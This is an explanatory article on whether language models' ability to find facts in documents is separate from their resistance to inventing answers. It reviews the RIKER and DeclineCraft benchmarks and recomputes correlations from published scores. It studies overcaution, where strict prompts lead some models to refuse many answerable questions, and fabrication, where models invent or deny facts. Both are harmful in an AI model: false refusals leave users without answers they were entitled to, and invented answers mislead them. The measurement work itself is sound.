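# Are finding information in a document and refusing to fabricate separate capabilities in language models?

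## What are the two abilities, and why might they be one?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. People often use these models to answer questions about documents, such as a contract, a set of reports or a whole archive. The model has to report the answer correctly if the documents contain it, and decline to answer rather than make something up if they don't.

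Take a short lease:

> Ruth Hale lets the flat at 14 Mill Lane to Tomas Osei from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027. The tenant pays rent of $1,450 on the first day of each month, and a security deposit of $1,600 before moving in. The landlord pays for water and the tenant pays for electricity.

Suppose a language model is given a lease and asked for the monthly rent. The lease lists it as $1,450, so the model need only find the right line and copy the number. If the model is then asked for the pet deposit, and the lease has no clause about pets, the only correct response is that the information is missing. JV Roig, a researcher at Kamiwaza AI, called these two abilities "distinct capabilities" in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), because some models were good at finding facts in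 documents but still invented facts that the documents did not contain.

### The vocabulary

A question is *unanswerable* when the supplied documents do not contain its answer. A detail may be missing, as with the pet deposit, or the person or thing may not appear at all, as with "What rent does Mr Petrov pay?" when no Mr Petrov has a lease. Two scores summarise a model's performance on many such questions, answerable and unanswerable. *Grounding accuracy* is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly from the documents. *Fabrication rate* is the share of unanswerable questions to which it gives a specific, invented answer. A model with a low fabrication rate has high *fabrication resistance*.

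The lease allows more than two outcomes, and several of them have names.

| Question | Response | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | "$1,450" | Correct answer |
| Monthly rent | "$1,600" | Reading error (the security deposit) |
| Monthly rent | "The rent is not in the lease" | False refusal: abstaining although the answer is there |
| Pet deposit | "The lease has no information on this" | Abstention, which is correct here |
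| Pet deposit | "$300" | Fabrication |
| Pet deposit | "Hale does not charge a pet deposit" | Premise denial: asserting that the thing does not exist |

Premise denial is easy to confuse with abstention. A lease without a pet clause doesn't settle whether Hale charges a pet deposit, because Hale may well charge one under some other agreement. A reading error and a false refusal lower grounding accuracy by the same amount, so a model that reads badly and a model that abstains too often can get the same score.

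Three sentences of a lease are too short to be much of a test. *Context length* is the amount of text a model receives at once, including both the documents and the question. It is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 32,000 tokens, Roig's main test collection has 110 documents, ten of them leases. At 200,000 tokens, it has 637 documents, with 60 leases among hundreds of sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations.

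Many organisations have more text than fits into any model's context, so they use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and the model answers from those. An answer can then also be missing because the search step didn't fetch it. If it fetches page one of a lease and the pet clause is on page three, a question about pets is unanswerable from what the model has received, even though a person with the full lease could answer it.

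One source of invented answers is *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model has stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as opposed to what it reads in the prompt. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an application from a student in Seoul who has more than 100,000 Instagram followers. One faulty response about him includes a YouTube channel, which the application doesn't mention but which popular people on Instagram often have.

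In the same paper, Lee and colleagues define "grounding" more strictly. A response is grounded only if it uses every necessary fact in the context and adds nothing from outside it. They split texts into single facts and compute recall (the share of the necessary facts that appear in the response) and precision (the share of the response's facts that appear in the context), then combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.6 gives 0.72, and so does the reverse. F1 is a sensible way to grade a whole response, but because it combines completeness and restraint, it cannot show whether a model has one without the other. Grounding accuracy, as defined above, covers only answerable questions.

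### Why one ability is the natural guess

Someone looking for the rent in a lease can stop reading at the line that states it, but someone who wants to say that the lease contains no pet deposit has to read the whole document without missing anything. On the view that the two abilities are one, reporting an absence is a harder test of the same skill, and a model that is good at finding things should also be good at recognising when there is nothing to find. Roig describes this assumption as natural ("two sides of the same coin") before rejecting it.

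The better a model reads, the stronger the evidence that a fact is absent when the model fails to find it. Suppose that half of all questions are answerable, and that a model's search (whatever computation it uses to bring the relevant text to bear on the answer) finds 90% of the facts that are present and never returns a false one. Out of 100 questions, 55 searches find nothing, 50 because the fact is absent and 5 because the search missed it. The fact is therefore absent in 91% of the searches that find nothing. If the search finds only 60% of the facts that are present, that figure drops to 71%. Poor reading can also produce a wrong specific answer directly, as when a model gives the $1,600 security deposit as the pet deposit.

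This argument establishes that good abstention needs good search, but not that good search is enough. A model can search well, find nothing and still answer $300, because the question presupposes that a pet deposit exists, many leases have one, and $300 is an ordinary figure in text about flats and pets. The model also needs something that makes it abstain when its search finds nothing.

A system can also have a low fabrication rate without being able to find information. A one-line program that answers every question with "not in the documents" has a fabrication rate of zero, but it can't read. A low fabrication rate alone is therefore not proof of any ability, and evaluators have to check a model's false refusals before crediting it with one.

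### Four readings of the two scores

Finding information in a document and refusing to fabricate may be two separate capabilities. If so, a model could gain one without the other, and no amount of improvement in finding facts would guarantee that the model would invent fewer.

Alternatively, both scores may measure one general ability. Better reading would help a model both find information and notice when it is missing. Differences between the scores would then come from noise or from one set of questions being harder than the other.

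A compromise view is that models have one ability plus an *answer threshold*, the amount of apparent evidence a model needs before it answers instead of abstaining. Two models could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions equally well and still fabricate at very different rates, because one of them answers with less evidence. A lower fabrication rate would then come with more false refusals.

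Finally, there may be more than two abilities. Detecting that Mr Petrov has no lease, keeping a security deposit apart from a pet deposit, and setting parametric knowledge aside could each be a separate skill. "Fabrication resistance" would then refer to several skills, and a model could have some of them and lack the rest.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Calling something a "capability" is a stronger claim than calling it a "score", and much of the disagreement depends on that difference. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity (or disposition), which is what it tends to do.

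There is a mathematical version of the contrast in the work of Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability always helps. They start from a standard formula in psychological testing, in which the probability of success on a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply success rises as the level passes the difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, so the chance of success is one half when θ equals b. A disposition works differently, because a system can have too much of it as well as too little. For dispositions they multiply two such curves:

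P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

The resulting probability of success is high when θ is between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and it falls on both sides of that range. The constant A scales the peak probability to 1.

One disposition that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure is ultracrepidarianism, which Romero and colleagues define as the tendency to express a view without the necessary information. A model that scores low may withhold answers it could have given correctly, while one that scores high answers confidently, and often wrongly, about things beyond its knowledge. This disposition is very close to the answer threshold, with a low score corresponding to a high threshold.

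When the second formula is applied to the lease, θ is readiness to answer. On the rent question, which the lease answers, no degree of readiness is too much, so U goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1, and the formula reduces to the one for a capability. On the pet-deposit question, which the lease doesn't answer, the lower limit drops out instead, and more readiness only hurts. On a test with only answerable questions, readiness to answer therefore raises the score as if it were reading skill, while on a test with only unanswerable ones, reluctance does so as if it were skill at spotting gaps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the related complaint that existing tests of dispositions often mix up disposition and capability when the test situations vary in difficulty.

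One rough way to check whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones is to add "If the answer is not in the lease, reply N/A" to the prompt. If the model stops inventing pet deposits but still reports rents, it could already distinguish the two cases and just tended not to abstain. If it also starts refusing questions about rent, the instruction has raised its threshold for answering without improving its ability to tell the questions apart.

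### What would count as separate

In the weakest, statistical sense, the two abilities are separate if, across many models, the score on one is a poor predictor of the score on the other. Tables of scores provide direct evidence about this, as do two methods that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list for inferring abilities from such tables. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores rise and fall together, and item response theory estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. A drawback of both methods is that the results depend on which systems and tests are included.

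If the two scores vary independently, that is reason enough to test both abilities before relying on a model, but it doesn't establish that they are separate capabilities, because a difference in the threshold for answering can also make the scores diverge. For example, take two hypothetical models that sort questions equally well and never misread a fact. The first answers on thin evidence and has a grounding accuracy of 95% and a fabrication rate of 40%. The second answers only on stronger evidence and has a grounding accuracy of 80% and a fabrication rate of 10%. The second fabricates a quarter as often, but it also abstains on 20% of the answerable questions, compared with 5% for the first. Correlated scores can mislead as well. A developer who works hard on one ability will probably work hard on the other, and the scores will then rise together even if the abilities have little in common.

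In a more demanding, causal sense, the two abilities are separate if a change in conditions, such as a longer context, or some course of training moves one score and leaves the other where it was. Researchers call it a *dissociation* when one ability is high, or changes, while the other is low or does not change. A dissociation in one direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because if unanswerable questions are simply harder, anything that weakens a model slightly will lower its performance on them first. The evidence is much stronger if the opposite case also occurs, where grounding accuracy falls and the fabrication rate holds steady without a general rise in abstention. The strongest evidence would be a training method that cuts fabrication without adding false refusals, because merely shifting the model's threshold for answering should not produce that result.

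In the strongest sense, two abilities are separate if they rely on different mechanisms inside the model. Between its input and its output, a model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter partway through. If altering one set changed how often the model invents pet deposits but left its answers about rent intact, and altering another set did the reverse, that would be about the strongest possible evidence for two capabilities. The separation probably wouldn't be complete, since both questions require the model to process the same lease. Two abilities can also share early steps, such as locating the right lease among 637 documents, and diverge only when the model either produces a figure or abstains.

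## How is each ability tested and scored?

In a reading-comprehension test, a model answers questions about a passage. If every answer is in the passage, the model never needs to abstain, so its score measures only how well it finds answers. In 2018, Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions to an existing reading test. A model now also had to abstain when the passage contained no answer, and one that always picked the most likely phrase in the passage got every unanswerable question wrong.

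Gregory Kamradt's 2023 needle-in-a-haystack test uses far longer text and has no unanswerable questions. Kamradt placed one random fact (the needle) in a long text and asked the model for it, repeating this at various context lengths. Roig objects that this is closer to pattern-matching than to understanding a document, and that the needle is easy to find because it doesn't belong there. A line from a cake recipe is easier to spot among 60 leases than one tenant's rent is among 59 other rents.

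Researchers have since built harder versions. In Sequential-NIAH, the model has to extract several facts in chronological order, and in NeedleChain, every piece of the text is necessary for the answer. Models with near-perfect scores on the original test struggle on NeedleChain, according to Roig's survey. But these versions still test only finding. They can't distinguish a model that always gives its best guess from one that would abstain if the needle were missing, because both can get full marks.

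In 2023, Chen and colleagues published RGB, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It scores "negative rejection", which means declining to answer when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, separately from other RAG skills.

### How RIKER builds a test

RIKER, Roig's method, also scores the two abilities separately. Its main novelty is that Roig writes the answers before the documents. This avoids the usual process of reading existing documents and writing down what is in them, which is slow. It is especially slow for unanswerable questions, because someone has to check all 637 documents to confirm that no lease among them names a Mr Petrov.

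A program fills pools of names, addresses, amounts and other details, then draws from them to fill a database of leases. The database records each lease's landlord, tenant, property and rent, and which optional clauses it contains and which it lacks. Templates then turn the records into documents, with random variation in tone, section order and standard legal wording. No language model writes any of the text. Finally, the program generates questions and looks up or computes the answers in the database. For instance, a single query gives the total rent that Ruth Hale receives in a given month.

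The same people appear throughout the collection. An agent who closes a lease also files the field reports about it and is the subject of staff evaluations. Roig calls this a "Coherent Simulated Universe". It makes questions across several documents meaningful, but it also makes invented people harder to spot. Their names come from the unused part of the same pool of names, so Mr Petrov looks like any other tenant who might have had a lease.

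With a different random seed, the program produces new documents of the same structure, which no model can have memorised. Roig ran four models on four separately generated collections of about 128,000 tokens to see whether the seed affected the scores. The overall accuracy of the two strongest models varied by 1.5 percentage points across the collections, and the weakest model's accuracy varied by 6.1 points.

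This control makes the documents less realistic. They have no scanning errors, no contradictions between sources and little specialist jargon. Roig claims that a system that can't extract facts from these documents will fail on real ones, but that passing this test doesn't guarantee a system can handle real documents.

RIKER's questions come in twelve levels. The examples below adapt them to Hale's lease.

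| Level | Task | Example | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L01 | Read a stated fact | What is the monthly rent? | Grounding |
| L02 | Make a small inference | How long does the lease run? | Grounding |
| L03 | Read an optional section | What is the pet deposit? | Grounding |
| L04 | Combine facts within one document | How much is due by the end of 1 March 2026? | Grounding |
| L05 | Count | How many leases does Hale have? | Aggregation |
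| L06 | Add up or average | What is Hale's total monthly rent? | Aggregation |
| L07 | Compare | Does Hale or another landlord have more leases? | Aggregation |
| L08 | List | Who are Hale's tenants? | Aggregation |
| L09 | Follow several steps | When does Hale's latest lease end? | Aggregation |
| L10 | Reason about dates | How many leases were active last summer? | Aggregation |
| L11 | Handle a person or thing that appears nowhere | What rent does Mr Petrov pay? | Fabrication |
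| L12 | Handle a detail missing from a real document | What is the pet deposit, in a lease with no pet clause? | Fabrication |

Roig reports aggregation separately from the other two scores. A wrong total can come from a missed lease, a misread rent or bad arithmetic, and he doesn't want to call all of that hallucination.

In the main experiment of Roig's first study, about half the questions are about single documents, 40% require aggregation and only 10% are unanswerable. The smallest collection has 110 questions, so about eleven test fabrication. A model that invents an answer to one of those eleven on every run has a fabrication rate of 9%. Roig added an experiment with 150 grounding questions and 150 unanswerable ones per set, which gives a much more reliable estimate.

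A program marks the replies against the answer key. It requires an exact match for names and yes-or-no answers, extracts numbers while tolerating differences in format, and compares lists ignoring order. The same reply therefore always gets the same mark. Roig rejects the common alternative of using another language model as judge because earlier research has documented twelve kinds of bias in such judges, including a preference for long answers and for their own output.

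### Where the two scores overlap

L03 is an awkward case because it overlaps with L12. Roig's example for L03 is the pet deposit, and he notes that the correct answer may be "N/A". His example for L12 is the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The same question therefore counts towards grounding at L03 and fabrication at L12.

Roig doesn't report how many L03 questions have "N/A" as their answer, so the size of the overlap is unknown. If the four grounding levels had equal numbers of questions and half of those at L03 had the answer "N/A", a model that read every fact correctly but always invented missing ones would have a grounding accuracy of 87.5%. The 12.5% it got wrong would all be fabrications rather than failures to find facts.

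This overlap biases the results against Roig's claim that the abilities are distinct. Inventing answers lowers both scores and abstaining correctly raises both, which makes the scores more similar. If the scores still diverge, L03 is not the cause.

The fabrication rate has its own problem because it combines L11 and L12. Roig values L11 most. Nobody called Petrov exists in the collection, so he counts any specific answer as an unambiguous fabrication. That seems right about the answer, but it is less certain that the model invented the figure. It may have confused Petrov with a tenant of a similar name and copied that tenant's rent. This kind of mistake is even easier on L12, since the lease is real and includes a security deposit. The answer key shows only that the reply was wrong, so the fabrication rate probably includes some reading errors. One could partly check this by using the database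 to look up whether the wrong figure occurs in the documents, then reporting copied and invented figures separately.

Roig also reports a combined score, which he calls faithfulness, for L01 to L04, L11 and L12. This score does little to distinguish the abilities because there are about five grounding questions for every unanswerable one. A model with 90% grounding accuracy that fabricates an answer to every unanswerable question would score 75%, the same as a model with 70% grounding accuracy that never fabricates.

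### Four ways to make a question unanswerable

The questions about the pet deposit and Mr Petrov are both unanswerable, but recognizing this takes different work. Mr Petrov is invented, so one failed search for his name is nearly enough. The pet deposit is a missing detail, so the model has to find the right lease, read all of it and avoid giving a nearby figure as the answer. A combined fabrication rate wouldn't show whether a model handles one kind of question well and the other badly.

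How the detail came to be missing may matter too. RIKER uses templates to generate a lease without the pet clause from the start. The benchmark RefusalBench starts with a question that a passage does answer, then alters the passage or the question until it doesn't. A careless deletion can leave traces, such as a reference to a deleted section, and a model might abstain because of them.

Other questions have false premises. Hale's lease says that the landlord pays for water, but the question "How much does the tenant pay for water each month?" assumes that the tenant does. A good reply would use the lease to correct this assumption, rather than say that the lease has no information on it. A test built from such questions rewards contradicting the question, which would be unwarranted for the pet deposit.

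A fourth method uses facts that are newer than the documents. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds such a test from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The models could search only the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the 300 unanswerable questions came from pages created later. One question is how much protection copper horse armor gives. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper, which was added that summer.

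The item in question exists, unlike Mr Petrov. One model, Qwen3 32B, said that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points of protection. It gives 4, and an old wiki was no basis for denying that the item exists.

DeclineCraft also differs from RIKER in letting models use what they learned in training as well as the wiki pages, so a question counts as unanswerable only if neither contains the answer. This is harder to guarantee than a gap in a database. Thakur and colleagues checked it by asking the models all 300 questions without any pages. The best score was 19.8%, from a model whose training data predate all the later pages. They attribute this to lucky guesses based on older rules of the game, which is plausible because a new copper tool often works like an old iron one. It also means that an answer can be true even when neither source supports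 it.

Whichever method evaluators use, they have to make sure that unanswerable questions aren't worded differently from answerable ones. Otherwise a model could learn to abstain based on wording, without checking the documents. Thakur and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell their answerable and unanswerable questions apart by wording alone. It scored 0.57 with the names of game items removed and 0.80 with them left in, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The higher score is hard to avoid because new items have new names. RIKER's shared pool of names should help with this, although Roig doesn't report a comparable check.

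### Scoring choices that change the result

Even when the questions stay the same, the marking rules can change which model looks better. Thakur and colleagues count a reply as a correct abstention only if the model admits that it lacks the answer, without guessing or denying that the thing asked about exists (premise denial). Under this rule, models given five wiki passages per question abstained correctly on 56.4% of unanswerable questions on average. The average was 70.2% when the researchers also accepted premise denials.

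Some models deny far more than others, so the change of rule doesn't affect them equally:

| Model or family | Denials count as wrong | Denials count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.1% | 73.9% |

Command A looks twice as good as Qwen3.5 under one rule and slightly worse under the other. The choice of rule also affects whether newer models score better at abstaining than older ones. They did not under the strict rule (a rank correlation of −0.16, not statistically significant), but they did when denials were accepted (0.47).

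The strict rule fits a test about a changing world, but it's less clear that it fits a closed collection like RIKER's. "No tenant called Petrov appears in these documents" is true of the documents and a good abstention, while "Mr Petrov does not rent a flat" claims more than they show. Roig accepts "Unknown" for L11 and "N/A" for L12, "or equivalent", but doesn't list the equivalents, so it isn't clear how RIKER marks either sentence.

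#### Wrong answers and false refusals

Grounding accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from false refusals, which is reasonable if the aim is only to measure how often a user gets the right figure.

DeclineCraft separately reports the share of answerable questions a model attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash can run with or without "thinking", a stretch of written reasoning before the reply. Without thinking, it attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions and scored 56.8% for accuracy. With thinking, it attempted 96.0% and scored 69.7%. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from refusing fewer questions, which the accuracy scores alone would not show. On the questions it did attempt, its accuracy was almost the same, at 72.2% without thinking and 72.6% with it.

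This comparison has its own weakness, since the questions attempted differed between the two settings. A model that skips hard questions will look more accurate on the rest, so accuracy is best read alongside the number of questions attempted.

#### What the prompt permits

Evaluators also decide whether to tell the model that it may abstain. Thakur and colleagues do, and their prompt gives the model a sentence to use when it abstains. Even when abstaining is allowed, the exact wording of the prompt has a large effect. Under their prompt, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained correctly on 35.7% of unanswerable questions. The same model abstained correctly on 75.7% under a prompt that another research group had designed for a model trained to abstain, but it then attempted only 75.9% of the answerable questions.

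A stricter prompt can make models decline more questions, including answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues tried the RefusalBench prompt, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied text, on a sample of their questions, with one passage per question. Six models, in nine settings, declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With the researchers' own prompt, the same models had declined 5–19% of the answerable ones.

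Those refusals should not all be counted as false. For answerable questions, the model received the passage the question was based on in only 46% of cases, so a model that followed the instruction was often right to decline. An evaluator who labels questions as answerable in advance will sometimes mark a correct refusal as an error.

The required reply format causes a similar problem. Roig adds instructions such as "Reply with only the number" to his questions so that a program can score the answers. This is harmless when the question asks for the rent. But if it asks for a pet deposit that the lease doesn't mention, "N/A" breaks the instruction, while "0" follows it but could mean either that no deposit is due or that the lease doesn't mention one. An answer key that accepts only "N/A" and its equivalents would count "0" as a fabrication. A model that follows instructions strictly could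 therefore seem more likely to fabricate than one that ignores them.

Leaving the instruction out of the unanswerable questions wouldn't solve this, because its absence would show which questions they were. It would be better to add "Reply with only the number, or N/A if the documents do not give one" to every question. However, this wording reminds the model that some answers are missing, which most people asking about a lease don't do, so the test would measure the fabrication rate under favourable conditions.

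The RIKER paper doesn't include the full prompts, so it's unclear whether they offer "Unknown" as a reply or which levels ask for only a number. But Roig says he is releasing the raw replies from his second study, which should show how many of the replies counted as fabrications are actually zeros or denials.

#### Who decides what a reply means

An answer key works well for short replies, but for free text a person or a program has to decide whether each reply abstains, denies or answers. Thakur and colleagues used a language model, whose decisions matched the majority of three student annotators on 96% of the 70 replies they compared.

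The annotators agreed less well with one another, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement rose to 0.67 when abstention and denial counted as one category. Most of the disputed replies contained the abstention sentence from the prompt followed by a statement that the item doesn't exist. So the distinction between abstention and denial, on which the comparison of Command A and Qwen3.5 depends, is somewhat unclear even to people.

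Some questions can be answered from the document and others cannot, and each kind has three possible outcomes. RIKER's grounding accuracy groups wrong answers with refusals, and DeclineCraft's main abstention score groups denials with fabrications.

| Question | Outcome | Effect in RIKER | Effect in DeclineCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct | Raises grounding accuracy | Counts as an attempt and scores 1 |
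| Answerable | Wrong | Lowers grounding accuracy | Counts as an attempt and scores 0, or 0.5 if partly right |
| Answerable | Refused | Lowers grounding accuracy | Counts as no attempt and scores 0 |
| Unanswerable | Abstained | Lowers the fabrication rate | Counts as a correct abstention |
| Unanswerable | Denied | Unclear, since Roig doesn't list the accepted equivalents | Does not count as a correct abstention, except under the lenient rule |
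| Unanswerable | Fabricated | Raises the fabrication rate | Does not count as a correct abstention |

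## What did the largest study find, and do its numbers show two capabilities?

Roig published the first RIKER results in January 2026, covering 33 models and over 21 billion tokens. He ran each test eight times at one temperature, 0.4. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.) In the March 2026 study, he tested 35 models on 172 billion tokens at four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, again with eight runs at each. He also used three makes of processor to check that hardware made no real difference.

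All 35 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They range from 1 billion to several hundred billion weights. Roig tested what was available around Christmas 2025 and left out proprietary models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

The study is less precise than its token counts suggest, because models reread the same documents for every question. Its precision depends more on the number of different questions. Roig doesn't give that number for March, but his percentages at 32,000 tokens fit 126 answerable and 126 unanswerable questions, each asked eight times. If so, the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%, is 12 replies out of 1,008. Even if the eight repeats added no information, a fabrication rate of 50% would have a standard error of only about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to compare models whose rates are far apart.

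Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, sells AI software to businesses, and he acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the findings with another test framework. A later report on 54 models, Signal65's *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (2026), doesn't provide that replication, because Signal65 developed RIKER jointly with Kamiwaza and supplied processors for both of Roig's studies.

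### The case for two capabilities

Roig's best evidence is the contrast between GLM 4.5 Air and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. At 32,000 tokens, the only length at which he tested all 35 models, GLM's grounding accuracy was 91.47% and Llama's was 90.18%, but their fabrication rates were 3.37% and 49.50%. If each model did give 1,008 replies of each kind, GLM answered 13 more of the answerable questions correctly than Llama, while GLM fabricated 34 times and Llama 499 times.

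These are best-case figures. For each score, Roig used the temperature and hardware that gave the best result, so a model's two scores can come from different settings. The comparison changes little at the settings with the best overall accuracy, where GLM 4.5 Air had 91.07% grounding and 5.75% fabrication, against 89.95% and 53.04% for Llama 3.1 70B. The rest of this section uses scores from these settings unless it says otherwise, so that a model's two scores come from the same setting.

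Models with nearly the same grounding accuracy fabricated at very different rates. Llama 4 Maverick had a grounding accuracy of 96.73%, among the highest in the study, and fabricated answers to 28.67% of the unanswerable questions. MiniMax M2, with 96.63% accuracy, fabricated answers to 6.65% of them, and Qwen3 235B, with 96.23%, to 20.24%. These differences make it harder to attribute fabrication to poor reading, even in a model with 90% grounding accuracy.

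There is another case in the results that Roig doesn't discuss. Qwen3 comes in several sizes, and four of them show the two scores improving at different points:

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.9% | 21.3% |

Between 4 and 8 billion weights, the fabrication rate halves while grounding accuracy barely changes. Between 14 and 32 billion, grounding accuracy rises by 8 points while the fabrication rate barely changes. Each measure therefore improves at a step where the other barely moves, which the comparison of GLM and Llama doesn't show in both directions, but four models are too few to establish a rule.

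### How strongly the scores are related

Roig concluded in March that grounding and fabrication resistance are "distinct, weakly correlated properties". He doesn't report a correlation coefficient, so the coefficients below are calculated from the scores in his results table.

The usual coefficient is

r = Σ(g − ḡ)(f − f̄) / √(Σ(g − ḡ)² × Σ(f − f̄)²),

where g is a model's grounding accuracy, f is its fabrication rate, and ḡ and f̄ are the averages across models. It is −1 if the fabrication rate falls in an exact straight line as grounding accuracy rises, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For the 35 models, the top of the fraction is about −7,689 and the bottom about 11,161, so r is −0.69.

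That correlation isn't weak. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in fabrication rates that a straight line based on grounding accuracy accounts for, which is 47%. The other 53% is unexplained.

Leaving out the seven models with grounding accuracy below 80% changes r only slightly, to −0.67. This check matters because a few very poor models can create a correlation by being bad at everything. Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, answered only 15% of the answerable questions correctly. The rank correlation across all 35 models, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, is −0.80.

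The January study gives two more estimates, one from its main test and one from the expanded test, which used four sets of 150 unanswerable questions but covered only ten models. (Roig gives the length of the expanded test as 32,000 tokens in one place and 128,000 in another, and the token count fits the shorter one.) All ten models were also in the March study, so one can compare the same ten across all three tests:

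| Test at 32,000 tokens | Unanswerable questions | r, all models tested | r, the same ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, main | About 11 | −0.49 (33 models) | −0.78 |
| January, expanded | 600 | −0.93 (10 models) | −0.93 |
| March | About 126 | −0.69 (35 models) | −0.70 |

The only correlation that looks weak comes from the test with eleven unanswerable questions. This is expected, because a score based on so few questions has more random error, which weakens its correlation with other scores.

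On the expanded test, grounding accuracy predicted fabrication resistance very well for these ten models, accounting for 86% of the variation in fabrication rates. This result doesn't depend on Granite 4 Small, the model weakest at grounding, since the correlation without it is −0.95. Yet Roig drew the finding "Grounding ability does not predict fabrication resistance" from this same test.

Ten models is still a very small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.93 runs from −0.72 to −0.98. In March, the interval runs from −0.12 to −0.92 for the same ten models and from −0.46 to −0.83 for all 35. These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the models were unrelated. Many share a developer, and two entries are the same Qwen3 235B stored at different numerical precision.

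#### Two reasons the correlation may mislead

Part of the correlation may come from the L03 questions whose correct answer is "N/A", because inventing an answer to one of them lowers grounding accuracy. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that these make up an eighth of the grounding questions, and that models fabricate on them as often as elsewhere. A model with a fabrication rate of 57% would then lose about 7 points of grounding accuracy, while one with a rate of 2% would lose almost none. Grounding accuracy ranges over only 18 points among the 28 better readers, so this overlap could affect the correlation substantially. Roig could settle the question by recalculating the correlation without those questions.

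The overall correlation is also a poor guide to differences among the models with the highest grounding accuracy. Twelve models in the March study scored above 94%. Their fabrication rates ranged from 1.88% to 28.67%, and the correlation between the two measures was only −0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. A narrow range of scores usually weakens a correlation, so this doesn't prove that the relationship is different among the top models. But someone choosing a model would probably choose from this group, and grounding accuracy would give them little help in avoiding fabrication.

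Among the 28 better readers, grounding accuracy has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on aggregation, which requires a model to combine facts across documents. Its correlation with fabrication resistance is weaker, at 0.67 once the sign is reversed. Some of the closer relationship with aggregation is built in, because aggregation questions require a model to find facts first. Still, fabrication resistance seems to depend on something that affects the two reading scores less.

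### What the Gap score measures

Roig supports his claim with a different calculation, which he calls the Gap:

Gap = grounding accuracy + fabrication rate − 100.

He reasons that if the two scores were simply inversely related, a model with 90% grounding accuracy should fabricate about 10% of the time, so he treats a positive Gap as fabrication beyond what grounding accuracy predicts. He calls models with a Gap below +5 "well-calibrated" and describes those above +15 as good at retrieval but prone to fabricate. Llama 3.1 70B has a Gap of +39.7 on its best-case scores.

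But the Gap is the fabrication rate minus the error rate on answerable questions, so it is zero only when the two rates are equal, and a shared ability needn't make them equal. If a school sets an easy maths exam and a hard one, the same students may come top in both, but a student who gets 10% of the easy exam wrong will probably get more than 10% of the hard one wrong. If both scores depend on one ability, they should rise and fall together, which correlation measures.

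The testing formula from earlier, P = σ(a(θ − b)), shows how large a Gap a single ability can produce. If every model has one ability level θ for both kinds of question, and unanswerable questions have a higher difficulty b but the same a, then a model's odds of success on an unanswerable question are a fixed fraction of its odds on an answerable one. If that fraction is one third, a model with 90% grounding accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 on answerable questions and 3 to 1 on unanswerable ones, so it fabricates answers to 25% of the unanswerable questions.

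The last column below gives the fabrication rate on the straight line that best fits the 28 better readers in March.

| Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate with a single ability | Gap | Fabrication rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43% | +23 | 42% |
| 90% | 25% | +15 | 25% |
| 97% | 8% | +5 | 13% |

The fraction of one third is chosen to match the line at 90%, so the agreement there is not evidence. The other rows show that improving a single ability can turn a "fabrication-prone" model into an almost "well-calibrated" one. Real models follow roughly the same curve. At 90% grounding accuracy, the typical fabrication rate is about 25%, not the 10% assumed in Roig's formula.

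A better way to find unusual models is to measure how far each one is from the fitted line. The results differ from those of the Gap:

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate | Gap | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% | +43 | 28 points above |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 57.4% | +38 | 16 points above |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.7% | +25 | 16 points above |
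| Llama 4 Scout | 82.2% | 44.4% | +27 | 6 points above |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 41.7% | +22 | 1 point above |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 22.4% | +5 | 15 points below |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.1% | 5.8% | −3 | 17 points below |

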